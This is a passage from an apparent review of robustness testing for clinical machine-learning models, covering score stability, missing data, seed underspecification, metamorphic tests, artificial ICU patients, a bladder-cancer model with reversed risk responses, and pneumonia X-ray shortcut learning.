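The researchers measured variation with the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean. In repeated measurements of control samples, pooled from the plasma of selected patients, the model's score had an average CV of 2.5%, compared with 12.0% for the seven steroids. The researchers also took three samples on different days from each of 77 patients. Within patients, the score varied by 7%, aldosterone by 38%, and the aldosterone-to-renin ratio, the usual screening test, by 46%. Two laboratories analysed the same 47 samples, and their scores agreed closely with negligible bias.

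Averaging is probably part of the reason a score can be steadier than the measurements that go into it. If seven measurements each have an independent error of 12%, their simple average has an error of 12/√7, or about 4.5%. The steroid errors are unlikely to be fully independent, and the model does not take a simple average, but some of the errors should still cancel, which is a real advantage.

Saturation could also contribute. Many models compute an unbounded number *z* from the features and squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1:

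$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. In the invented cases below, *z* varies by the same amount over three days.

| *z* on three days | Score | CV of the score |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1 | 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 | 46% |
| 4, 5, 6 | 0.982, 0.993, 0.998 | 0.8% |
| −6, −5, −4 | 0.002, 0.007, 0.018 | 89% |

A score close to 1 looks extremely stable however much the steroid levels change. A score close to 0 has a huge coefficient of variation (CV) because the CV divides by a tiny mean, although a change from 0.002 to 0.018 wouldn't matter to any doctor. An average CV over 77 patients is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where their scores lie. It would be more useful to know how often a second sample moves a patient across the diagnostic threshold.

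A saturated score can be stable but wrong, as when a healthy person scores 0.99 on three different days. In a later study from the same group, *Advanced machine learning-based screening for primary aldosteronism with plasma steroids*, Zhang, Pamporaki and colleagues (2026) tested what is apparently the same steroid model, an earlier support vector machine with seven steroids, on 770 patients from a separate cohort. Its AUROC was 0.917 and its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy in people with and without the disease, was 0.821. They call the accuracy of the earlier models suboptimal for initial screening. Repeating the blood test would probably correct few of the mistakes, since the score would change little.

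### Missing values

The simplest test for missing data deletes values at random, perhaps 10%, 20% and then 40% of them, and scores the model at each step. In practice, data are seldom missing at random. For example, doctors order a lactate test when they are worried, and a small hospital may not offer it at night. Balendran and colleagues therefore include tests that delete values non-randomly or remove a feature, and one study in which a whole type of data was missing.

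When a measurement is missing, the value the software substitutes can matter as much as the fact that it is missing. In the two-feature model of oxygen and lactate, the patient with low oxygen and high lactate has a predicted risk of 50%. If the lactate result is missing and the software fills in a normal value, the predicted risk falls to 15%, and the patient no longer triggers an alarm set at 25%. Deleting values at random would produce such cases, but they would hardly affect an average over all patients.

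### A change of site, patients or treatment

External validation also tests robustness, but many things change at once. If a model does worse at a second hospital, the cause may be the equipment, the patients, the doctors' habits or all of these. External validation is also rare. Marconi and Cabitza searched nine leading medical informatics journals for 2010 to 2023 and found that only 3.7% of machine-learning articles reported it. The figure is approximate because they counted search terms in titles, abstracts and keywords. Of the 239 articles they found, 232 came from the last five years, which suggests that the practice is spreading.

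A robustness test is easier to interpret when only one thing changes. Many blood-pressure drugs alter renin, an enzyme that helps control aldosterone, so doctors often ask patients to stop or switch drugs before testing for primary aldosteronism. Zhang, Pamporaki and colleagues had blood results from 200 patients before and after this change. Three models that used steroids and potassium performed about the same before and after. Of three models that also used renin, two did significantly worse while patients were still on their usual drugs, and the third model's decline was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.059).

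The models with renin had scored higher in the ordinary external validation. One type of neural network, for example, had an AUROC of 0.951 with renin and 0.940 without it. Patients in that cohort had generally changed their drugs before screening, so the validation data included few cases in which renin is misleading. A hospital that chose a model by AUROC alone would have picked one that works less well for patients who cannot safely stop their medication.

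Subgroup tests work in the same way, comparing the model's performance across patients who differ in age, sex, skin type or kind of admission. A subgroup of 100 patients gives a noisy estimate, so a gap between subgroups may be due to chance, and a real gap may go undetected.

### Retraining with another random seed

Training a neural network involves chance. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines the network's initial settings and the order of the training cases. Developers usually treat the seed as irrelevant because different seeds give nearly the same test score.

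D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models may behave differently on data from other sources, and the developer can't tell from the test score how the returned model will behave there.

One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate of transmission and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, so the first weeks of data determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.1 per day, for example, fits β = 0.6 with *D* = 2 and β = 0.15 with *D* = 20 equally well, so accuracy on the early data cannot distinguish the two pairs. Yet infections peak at about 1.5% of the population with the first pair and about 30% with the second.

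The medical tests used networks designed for real use. The researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random start of the final training stage. Their AUROCs varied more between models on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new-camera set was smaller (287 images against 3,712), but a statistical test suggested that size alone did not explain the difference (*p* = 0.007). Two of the models had almost identical calibration on the four familiar types of camera but clearly differed on the new one.

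The evidence from skin images is weaker. Ten models that classify skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. The researchers report tests for four skin types, and only one result was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03). One such result in four tests would not be very surprising by chance, and the researchers present the finding as exploratory.

Retraining a model with different random seeds also helps to locate the cause of a failure. If every retrained copy fails in the same way at a new hospital, the training data probably contain a shortcut that any good learning algorithm would pick up. If only some copies fail, the training data were compatible with both outcomes, and the seed determined which one each copy reached. More data of the same kind may not help in either case, but in the second the developer already has a better model, if a stress test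 can identify it.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, found in simulations that variation of only about 1% between seeds substantially increases the evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model beats another. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) proposes measuring how widely each patient's predicted risk varies over repeated retrainings and how often the resulting recommendation changes. For example, if five retrainings give one patient risks of 0.18, 0.20, 0.21, 0.24 and 0.26, and the threshold is 0.22, two of the five models would flag the patient, even though all five could have the same AUROC.

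### Using noise to choose between models

When several models are equally accurate, Zhang, Tran and Weng (2025), in *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework*, suggest picking the one whose performance holds up best on noisy data. Their Perturbation Validation Framework makes many noisy copies of the validation set, here the cases that developers use to choose a model, by adding small random amounts to numerical features and occasionally switching categories. The developer scores every model on every copy, summarises each model's scores, for instance by their 25th percentile, and keeps the model with the highest result. The training data stay unchanged, so the models do not need retraining.

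Suppose model A scores 0.80, 0.78, 0.74, 0.70 and 0.66 on five noisy copies, and model B scores 0.79, 0.78, 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A has the best single score, but the framework selects B because its 25th percentile is higher (0.76, compared with 0.70 for A).

The framework never alters the labels, because wrong labels lower the measured accuracy of good models most. If a tester flips 10% of the labels, a perfect model's accuracy drops from 100% to 90%, while a model that guesses at random stays at about 50%. The gap between them shrinks even though neither model has changed.

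Zhang, Tran and Weng compared the framework with ordinary selection on a single validation set, using two public cancer datasets. They scored the chosen models on separate test data with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found. On the cervical cancer data, the framework chose the better model in 50.0% of comparisons and ordinary selection did in 33.3%, with the rest tied. On the breast cancer data, the figures were 52.0% and 16.0%.

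These results are best cases, since they come from the noise level that gave the framework its largest lead. The percentages are also consistent with totals of only 30 and 25 comparisons. The best noise level was 0.2 for the breast cancer data but one millionth for the cervical cancer data, which is so little noise that the advantage there can hardly come from tolerance to measurement error. The researchers found no noise level that suits every dataset and say that clinical experts may have to set it. That would return the framework to the basic rule of basing the size of the noise on real measurements.

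### What a summary score leaves out

A percentile is one way to reduce many test results to a single number. A mean is more common. Singh, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *ASD-Bench*, compared 17 versions of models that predict the result of autism screening from ten yes-or-no answers. They applied three kinds of change at three levels each: flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers, adding random noise of three sizes, and setting the one, two or three most important answers to zero. Their robustness score is one minus the mean loss of accuracy:

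$$R=1-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}(\text{acc}_0-\text{acc}_k)$$

Here acc₀ is the accuracy on unaltered data, acc*ₖ* the accuracy after change *k*, and *L* the number of changes.

If a model loses 0.02, 0.07 and 0.18 at three levels of noise, its mean loss is 0.09 and its *R* is 0.91. A model that loses 0.09 at every level has the same *R*. The first model is clearly preferable if ordinary measurement error corresponds to the lowest level, but much worse if a hospital's data are as noisy as the highest level. Reporting the loss at each level would show this difference and take no more than a line in a table.

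The mean robustness score can also mix realistic changes with unrealistic ones. For children, a random forest in ASD-Bench scored 0.887 and TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables, scored 0.763. Their average losses under random noise were 0.006 and 0.382. If all nine changes count equally, the average loss for the other six was about 0.17 for the random forest and 0.16 for TabPFN, so almost all of the difference in robustness comes from the noise test. That test turns a "yes" into something like 0.85 of a yes, which is not a possible answer on a questionnaire. Ticking the wrong box is a realistic mistake, but the flips and removals together give no reason to prefer the random forest.

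A loss of accuracy after an answer is flipped does not always indicate a fault in the model. The benchmark's labels come from questionnaire scores instead of clinicians' diagnoses, and a score of six or more suggests elevated autistic traits. Flipping one answer can take a child from six points to five. If the label is simply that cut-off, a model that had learned the scoring rule perfectly would change its output, and the benchmark would count this as an error. Setting an answer to zero has a similar effect, because zero is a valid answer, not a missing one.

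Accuracy is a poor basis for a robustness score when the outcome is rare. In the intensive-care data, 13.2% of patients died, so a model that stopped giving any warnings under noise would still be 86.8% accurate. If it had been 90% accurate on clean data, its loss of accuracy would be only 0.032, giving it a high robustness score of 0.968.

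## How are the two combined to find where a model fails, feature by feature?

Testers can find which measurements a model handles badly by using explanation methods to choose features to test, changing those features, and comparing the model's response with the one clinicians expect. A robustness score for the whole model does not give a hospital this information.

### The procedure

Suppose a hospital wants to check a model that predicts death in intensive care.

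1. Choose the features. The testers use a method such as SHAP to list the features, and the pairs of features, that most affect the output. They add any feature on which explanation methods disagree, since Padmanabhan and colleagues advise a closer look at those, and every feature that clinicians consider important, whatever its attribution. Closely related measurements, such as systolic and mean arterial pressure, go on the list as a group, since *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* warns that SHAP can divide the credit between them arbitrarily.

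2. Write down the expected response. For body temperature, the predicted risk might have to rise below 35 °C and above 39 °C, and cross the alarm threshold by 33 °C. The testers do this before they see any results, as they do with the limits in a noise test.

3. Vary one feature. The testers plot a response curve for each of many real patients.

4. Vary pairs of features. Two features at ten levels each give a grid of 100 predictions per patient. The grid can show, for example, that the model responds to low oxygen only when lactate is high.

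5. Mark the regions with few training patients. The testers count how many training patients fall into each cell of the grid. Where there are hardly any, the model is extrapolating, and even a sensible output there is weak evidence that the model is right.

6. Compare the response with the expectation. The predicted risk may move the wrong way, move too little, stay flat or jump between neighbouring values. These failures can have different causes, so the testers record them separately.

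7. Inspect the model where it fails. The testers can calculate attributions for the failed cases, look at the inner layers of a network, retrain with other seeds, or check the training data and labels.

8. State the limits as conditions of use. If the model does not respond to severe hypothermia, its instructions have to include that fact, and the ward needs another alarm for it.

### The cost of testing every combination

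Six vital signs at ten levels each have 10⁶, or a million, combinations for every starting patient. Varying one sign at a time takes only 60 predictions. All the pairs take 1,500, because six signs form 15 pairs and each pair has 100 combinations:

$$\binom{6}{2}\times 10^2 = 15\times 100 = 1{,}500$$

No doctor could write down the expected response for each of the million cells in the six-dimensional grid, although a computer could make the predictions. The training data would also be too sparse for a grid that size. Pias's team trained on about 14,800 patients, so at least 98.5% of the cells would be empty even if every patient fell into a different one. A grid for one pair of features would average about 148 patients per cell, although most patients would fall in the middle cells.

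Testing all pairs misses any failure that occurs only when three signs are abnormal at once. Testing all triples as well would require another 20,000 predictions per patient, so testers usually have to pick a few triples, for instance those that doctors recognise as a syndrome.

### Why importance alone is a poor guide

Testing only the features with the largest attributions would reduce the work further, but it would leave out any feature that the model wrongly ignores, because such a feature has an attribution near zero.

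| | Clinicians expect an effect | Clinicians expect no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Large attribution | Check the direction and size of the response | Look for a shortcut |
| Small attribution | Check whether the model wrongly ignores the feature | Lowest priority |

In one of Pias and colleagues' neural networks, blood oxygen ranked only 15th in importance, and lowering it barely changed the predicted risk. The network also responded inadequately to dangerous values of glucose and temperature, even though both ranked high.

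### Turning an expectation into a test

Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, write each expectation as a rule about two versions of the same patient. If *x* is the original record and *x′* is a version in which the patient is sicker, the predicted risk *f* must satisfy

$$f(x')\ge f(x)-\varepsilon$$

The tolerance ε is 0.01, so a fall in predicted risk of less than one percentage point does not count as a failure. Other rules require the predicted risk to stay almost the same. This approach, called metamorphic testing, can be used without knowing the patient's true risk.

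They propose 12 rules for intensive care, each based on a guideline or a consensus. One is that raising lactate above 4 mmol/L should not lower the predicted risk of death. They plan to have two or three intensive-care doctors review every rule, and to revise or drop any rule with less than 80% agreement. They also plan to check the expected directions against real patients.

A pilot on a public heart-disease dataset shows why those checks matter. Wu and colleagues tested three models against five simpler rules, using 61 test patients, without the doctors' review or the check against data. The models had AUROCs of 0.849 to 0.900 but broke most of the rules often. For instance, swapping the patient's sex changed the prediction by more than the rule allowed in 28% to 87% of cases. But sex is a real predictor of heart disease, so a good model may well break that rule.

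The models also broke the rule for ST depression, a sign of strain on the exercise electrocardiogram, in 77% to 87% of cases. That three different models all reversed such a well-established relationship is a reason to check the labels. The pilot reports disease in 54.5% of patients, whereas the original dataset records it in 139 of 303, or 46%. If someone had reversed the labels, the models' lower outputs would be correct.

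An inequality of this kind tests only the direction of the response, so a model that never changes its output passes it, just as it passes a noise test. *PMB-NN* (2026), a study of glucose forecasts in type 1 diabetes, therefore also measures the size of the response. Testing a death-risk model needs a similar requirement, such as a minimum rise in predicted risk or an alarm by the time the feature reaches a stated value.

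### Intensive-care models and artificial patients

Pias and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind. Besides the MIMIC-III data, they used 30,681 intensive-care cases from eICU and two sets of US cancer records, with 248,751 cases of breast cancer and 205,555 of lung cancer. The cancer models predict five-year survival.

The main tests compare three models trained on MIMIC-III. A logistic regression uses 714 summary statistics, such as the mean and the minimum of each measurement. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the measurements hour by hour and updates a running summary. A channel-wise LSTM first processes each measurement separately and then combines the results. It has about 153,000 parameters, compared with 7,569 in the plain LSTM.

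To make test cases, the researchers chose real patients who had survived and whose measurements were in the healthy range. They then replaced one or more vital signs with abnormal values over the 48 hours and left everything else unchanged. They called a value critical if it lay outside ranges taken from the medical literature.

| What they changed | Test cases |
|---|---|
| Six vital signs together | 126,950 |
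| Two vital signs | 42,500 |
| One vital sign | 7,075 |
| Coma-scale scores | 970 |
| Signs chosen by following the model's gradient | 12 |
| Total | 177,507 |

The models performed very differently depending on how many signs were abnormal. The table gives the share of critical cases that each model recognised and the number of gradient-guided cases.

| Model | One abnormal sign | Several abnormal signs | Gradient-guided (of 12) |
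|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% | 4 |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% | 8 |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% | 4 |

#### One sign at a time

The response curves show which abnormal values the models miss. The channel-wise LSTM barely responded to abnormal glucose or low oxygen. Rapid breathing raised its predicted risk only to about 0.05, below the alarm threshold of 0.22. The plain LSTM responded to rapid breathing, low temperature, and high and low systolic pressure, but missed slow breathing, fever, low oxygen and abnormal glucose.

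Logistic regression recognised at most one dangerous end of each range because it multiplies each statistic by a fixed coefficient. If the predicted risk rises as temperature falls, it must fall as temperature rises. More data would not give this model a U-shaped curve unless the developers added a suitable feature, such as the distance from normal temperature.

A transformer, a newer type of network that processes all the hours together, did better than the LSTM but still missed very slow breathing and high fever. Retraining the LSTM with artificial death cases added, or with more weight on the real ones, made little difference. Random forests responded well to most vital signs in both intensive-care datasets, although Pias and colleagues later group them with the tree-based models that respond poorly.

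#### The coma scale

The Glasgow Coma Scale adds up scores for eye opening (1 to 4), speech (1 to 5) and movement (1 to 6). A lower total means a more severe loss of consciousness. The channel-wise LSTM gave risks near zero to 15 combinations that count as severe injury. It gave a risk of 0.01 to a patient with a total of 10 and 0.58 to one with a total of 12, although the only difference was that the second patient moved better. The plain LSTM gave a much lower risk to a total of 7 than to a total of 9. Logistic regression was the most consistent here and gave every severe case a risk of at least 0.3.

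#### Several signs together

Varying two vital signs at once revealed more gaps. For example, logistic regression gave no alarm when breathing and heart rate were both low. When all six vital signs were critically high, its predicted risk fell below that of the healthy starting patient in every case. Thirteen of the 17 measurements had negative coefficients, so raising several of them at once lowered the predicted risk.

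The channel-wise LSTM did worst with one abnormal sign and best with several, so its single-sign curves alone would have been misleading about its performance on patients with many abnormalities.

#### Following the gradient

For the last 12 cases, the researchers let the LSTM's own slopes decide how a patient should deteriorate. They started from a healthy record and repeatedly changed it in the direction that most increased the model's error:

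$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\nabla_x L\big(f(x_t),\,0\big)$$

Here *L* is the error measured against the label 0 (survival), and η is the size of each step. The error grows as the predicted risk rises, so the search moves towards records with a higher predicted risk. In nine cases the search could change only one vital sign. In the other three it could change several, and it lowered oxygen, temperature and diastolic pressure.

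This search needs far fewer predictions than a full grid, but it favors the LSTM over the other models. The cases come from the LSTM's own gradient, so its predicted risk should rise in them. In the cases it detected, its average predicted risk was 0.22 or 0.23, close to the threshold.

Pias and colleagues infer from the search that oxygen is one of the LSTM's top features. This seems to contradict oxygen's rank of 15th and its flat response curve. Low oxygen may affect the model's output only once temperature has fallen. Varying oxygen and temperature together would test this.

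#### Inactive neurons

The researchers also recorded the activity of the 16 neurons in the LSTM's last inner layer. This activity hardly changed as glucose or diastolic pressure varied across its range. It changed sharply between 34 and 36 °C and at around 40 breaths per minute, which matches the model's response to low temperature and rapid breathing. On a scale from 0 to 1, average activity differed by 0.14 to 0.16 between the normal range and these two danger zones, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 for most other danger zones.

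The output layer receives only the values of these neurons, so if they don't change, the output can't change either. The activity map therefore doesn't independently confirm the flat curves, but it does show where the fault lies. The network has lost the information about glucose before its final step, so adjusting the alarm threshold or recalibrating the risks would not restore it.

### How realistic are the artificial patients?

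A prediction that disagrees with a test case's label is a failure only if the label is right, and the researchers inferred all but 18 of the labels from published healthy ranges. Many real patients with abnormal vital signs survive, so a correct model would not predict death for all of them.

The breast-cancer tests show that such labels can be far from reality. The researchers labelled tumours of grade 2, 3 or 4 as cases of low survival, but of the 81,749 patients with grade 3 tumours in the original data, 15,628 (19%) died within five years. A model that raises an alarm for few grade 3 patients may therefore be right, so the average accuracy of 48.9% that Pias and colleagues report for the breast-cancer model is a poor measure of its quality.

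The number of cases also overstates the amount of evidence, because all 176,525 cases with one, two or six altered vital signs come from the records of five patients. The choice of starting patient can greatly affect the result. In another of the breast-cancer tests, the researchers set the tumour grade to 3 in each patient's record, and the model raised an alarm for 7.4% of the women who had survived and 65.8% of those who had died. Starting with healthy patients makes the test as hard as possible for the model.

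#### One abnormal value in a healthy record

A patient whose temperature stays below 34 °C for two days would normally have other abnormal signs, such as a slow heart rate, but the artificial patient's heart rate, blood pressure and breathing are all normal. A low oxygen reading in an otherwise healthy record may come from a loose finger probe, and a model trained on real hospital data could have learned to give it little weight. The channel-wise LSTM did much better when several signs were abnormal, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

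Some combinations are nearly impossible. One of the plain LSTM's worst errors was on a patient with the lowest scores for eye opening and movement and the highest for speech, who would be holding a sensible conversation with closed eyes and no movement. It is hard to say what risk a model should assign such a patient.

Sweeping one feature can also make a tabular record inconsistent. Mean arterial pressure depends on systolic and diastolic pressure, so changing systolic pressure alone produces a record that no patient could have. In time series, the unaltered vital signs also keep a stable patient's measurement schedule, which would be wrong for a deteriorating patient.

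Filters catch only some of these problems. Wu and colleagues exclude values outside absolute limits, such as a systolic pressure below 80 mmHg in their pilot, but a combination of values can be impossible even when each value is possible. Testers can improve on this by recalculating dependent measurements, changing related signs together as they change in real patients, and starting from many patients, including sick ones. If the data contain even 30 real patients with severe hypothermia, comparing the artificial curve with the model's predictions for those patients and their outcomes is a useful check.

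#### The researchers' answer

Pias and colleagues accept that their test cases differ from the training data and that poor performance was partly expected. They measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the values in one dataset would have to move to match those in another. The distance from the training data was 33.4 for the cases with several altered signs and 12.4 for the ordinary test set. They argue that the failures are still unacceptable, because patients in such a condition could arrive at any hospital.

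That answer is fair for extreme values but weaker for strange combinations. The researchers calculated the distance for each feature separately and averaged them, so the measure cannot detect an impossible combination of individually possible values.

The headline figure of 66% needs the same caution. It appears in the abstract, but the main text does not derive it. There, the three models recognised on average 36.5% of the cases with steady abnormal signs and 44% of the deteriorating ones, so they would have missed 63.5% and 56%. Any such average also combines models that recognised between 6.2% and 69.3% of the same kind of case. Virginia Tech's news release, *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025), claims that 66% of critical injuries in hospitals would go unnoticed if the current models were in use. The study cannot support that claim, because the patients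 were artificial and the researchers had trained the models themselves.

The response curves are more convincing than the percentages. They show that logistic regression cannot recognise both ends of a range, and that the channel-wise LSTM ignores glucose when everything else is normal. In the news release, Danfeng Yao, who led the study, says her group is now testing other medical models, including large language models, on urgent tasks such as detecting sepsis. She told Axios (*AI failed to detect critical health conditions*, 2025) that models used in patient care need to incorporate medical knowledge.

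### A bladder-cancer model with reversed responses

A model's prediction can also change clearly with a feature, but in the wrong direction. *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (Abbas, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) applies both SHAP and a one-step sweep to an XGBoost model. The model uses 18 features of 435 patients in a British trial to predict whether early bladder cancer will return after treatment. XGBoost builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

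The researchers used established European risk systems to set the expected directions for seven features. For every patient, they changed one of these features to the next-worse value that occurred in the trial and checked whether the predicted risk fell. They repeated this for 50 versions of the model, each trained on a different part of the data.

| Feature made worse | Predicted risk fell | Correlation of feature with its SHAP value |
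|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2% | −0.66 |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | −0.85 |
| Tumour grade | 74.3% | −0.78 |
| Age | 40.0% | +0.34 |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | +0.87 |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | +0.84 |
| Earlier recurrence rate | 7.6% | +0.78 |

Adding carcinoma in situ, a flat but aggressive form of the cancer, to a patient's record usually lowered the predicted risk. Changing the tumour stage to a more advanced one lowered the predicted risk by as much as 21.8 percentage points.

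The results of Abbas and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that SHAP did not reveal the problem. The negative correlations in the table show the reversal of stage, grade and carcinoma in situ. The standard SHAP chart did not show it for stage or carcinoma in situ because the chart included only the ten most important features, and neither was among them. Anyone who had used that chart to choose features for testing would have missed both.

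The sweep still found failures that the SHAP correlations did not show. The number of tumours has a strongly positive SHAP correlation, yet in about one patient in five the predicted risk fell at some point as the number rose, even though the overall trend was right. Some of these falls may be tiny, since the researchers counted any fall as a failure. By a standard criterion, a model with 18 features needs 1,454 patients, more than three times as many as the trial had, so uneven risk curves are to be expected.

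#### A correct description of the wrong relation

The model reflected the trial data, in which the cancer returned in 45.1% of patients at stage Ta, where the tumour is confined to the bladder lining, but in 28.4% of those at stage T1, where it has grown deeper. Abbas and colleagues suspect that patients with more advanced tumours received more intensive treatment, although they could not test this directly. A failed comparison in step 6 therefore shows that the model conflicts with medical expectation, but the testers still have to find out why.

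A logistic regression trained on the same features learned much the same reversals. Its coefficient for carcinoma in situ was negative in all 50 versions, so a doctor could have spotted the problem by reading the coefficients, without running a sweep.

#### What the repair did

The researchers then retrained XGBoost with monotonic constraints, which prevent the predicted risk from falling as a chosen feature gets worse. This necessarily eliminated all the failures. The AUROC was 0.723 with the constraints and 0.718 without them, a difference easily explained by chance (*p* = 0.47).

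The repaired model hardly uses the features that had caused the trouble. Carcinoma in situ ranks last of the 18 features in importance, and tumour stage ranks second to last. Abbas and colleagues consider a model in which stage has no effect safer than one in which its effect is reversed, which is reasonable if another hospital treats advanced tumours differently. But Pias and colleagues counted a nearly flat response to a serious sign as a failure, so the constrained model would probably fail a test of how much its prediction changes, although it passes a test of whether the prediction changes in the right direction.

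#### Insulin and glucose

The same conflict arises in forecasting blood glucose, where the right direction is known because insulin lowers glucose. People with diabetes usually inject insulin when they eat, and they take more for larger meals. *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* explains that many models therefore link insulin to rising glucose.

A simulator of the body can supply the expected size of the response as well as its direction. *From Prediction to Practice* (2026) compares forecasts with simulated responses to changes in background insulin. At 30 minutes, three of the forecasting models had rank correlations between −0.66 and −0.84, so they ranked the effects of different doses in nearly the reverse order.

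Lower forecasting error does not solve this. In *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, a network without physiological knowledge predicted the next glucose value more accurately than one with built-in physiological rules. The network with the rules responded to insulin in the right direction, but removing the rule about direction reversed its response. A patient who chose a dose using such a reversed model could be seriously harmed.

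### From failures to conditions of use

A condition of use has to be something staff can check at the bedside. For the channel-wise LSTM, a useful condition would be that the score does not respond to a temperature below 34 °C when the other signs are normal, and that staff must keep a separate temperature alarm. A condition such as "not valid for patients unlike the training population" is true of every model and does not help staff.

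Pias and colleagues suggest building such conditions into the software. Fixed medical rules would first pick out patients with obviously dangerous values, and the model would assess only the rest. They admit that good rules for time series take a lot of manual work. Software could instead flag any patient who differs too much from the training data, but if it is too strict, it will flag more patients than staff can review.

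Some failures are a reason to limit how people use the prediction. The bladder-cancer model might still help rank patients in hospitals that treat the disease as the trial did, but doctors should not take its predictions as evidence that a patient with carcinoma in situ needs fewer check-ups.

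## Can the two methods reveal that an imaging model relies on the wrong cues?

Testing a model feature by feature requires a list of features, which images lack. A chest X-ray is a grid of brightness values, and a model can learn from the shape of the heart but also from a pacemaker, the lettering in a corner or the grain of a particular scanner. The examiner therefore has to find a suspicious cue before testing it. An explanation method can suggest one, and changing that cue in the image then shows whether the prediction depends on it.

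### Four possible results

| | Changing the cue moves the prediction | Changing the cue leaves the prediction as it was |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation highlights the cue | The model very probably relies on it | The explanation is wrong, or another cue takes over |
| The explanation does not highlight the cue | The explanation missed it, or the edit also changed something else | No sign that the model relies on this cue |

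Judging whether a model is wrong to rely on a cue requires medical knowledge. For example, a model that detects an enlarged heart should rely on the outline of the heart but not on a pacemaker.

Testers should add a suspected cue to images that lack it, as well as remove it from images that have it, because removal alone can miss the cue's effect. Suppose a pneumonia model is trained at two hospitals, one with far more pneumonia than the other. It predicts a 60% probability of pneumonia if an image has either the metal marker or the lettering style of the hospital with more pneumonia, and 10% otherwise. For an image with both cues, SHAP attributes 25 percentage points to each. Erasing the marker leaves the prediction at 60% because the lettering is still there, so an examiner who stopped at this point would wrongly dismiss the explanation. Pasting the marker onto an X-ray from the other hospital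 raises the prediction from 10% to 60%.

The opposite case, in which editing a cue changes the model's output but the heatmap doesn't highlight it, is common for cues that aren't confined to one part of the image. Scanner grain, for example, covers the whole image, so a heatmap can't single it out. If neither the explanation nor the edit shows that the model relies on a cue, that rules out reliance only on that cue and only for the images tested.

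### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

As far as Zech, Badgeley and colleagues knew in 2018, nobody had tested whether neural networks that read X-rays also work at other hospitals. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), they collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labelling criteria were also broader, since they included reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

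A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined. Its AUROC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone.

The combined score can exceed both of the others because it also compares patients from different hospitals. With the two hospitals' overall rates of pneumonia, about 73% of the pairs in the AUROC compare a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who does not. A model that recognised only the hospital would rank all of these pairs correctly, along with half of the 25% of pairs within one hospital, for an AUROC of roughly 0.86. Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a trivial model that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's rate of pneumonia, which had an AUROC of 0.861.

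The researchers trained a network to recognise the hospital from the image, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. They then drew heatmaps of 7 by 7 cells for 100 NIH images. On average, 36 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially informative, because technicians place a metal token there to mark left or right. Erasing the token would not have hidden the hospital, though, because most of the other cells also identified it.

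These heatmaps come from the network that recognises hospitals, not the one that detects pneumonia, so they show only that the cue was available. The evidence that pneumonia models use it comes from changing the training data. Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

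| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the models scored on new patients from the same two hospitals, but none of this gain carried over to Indiana. The imbalance may also have made the models worse in Indiana, but this is less certain. The Indiana data contain only 39 images with pneumonia, so the confidence interval for the lowest score (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps with that for the balanced model (0.645 to 0.819).

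A shortcut can also inflate a score without fully replacing the medical signal. The network trained on both hospitals' original data scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 for a network trained only on NIH data and 0.756 for one trained only on Mount Sinai data. These differences may be due to chance because there were so few cases, but they don't suggest that the combined network had learned only to tell hospitals apart.

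Developing a model for a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

### COVID-19 and the new hospitals

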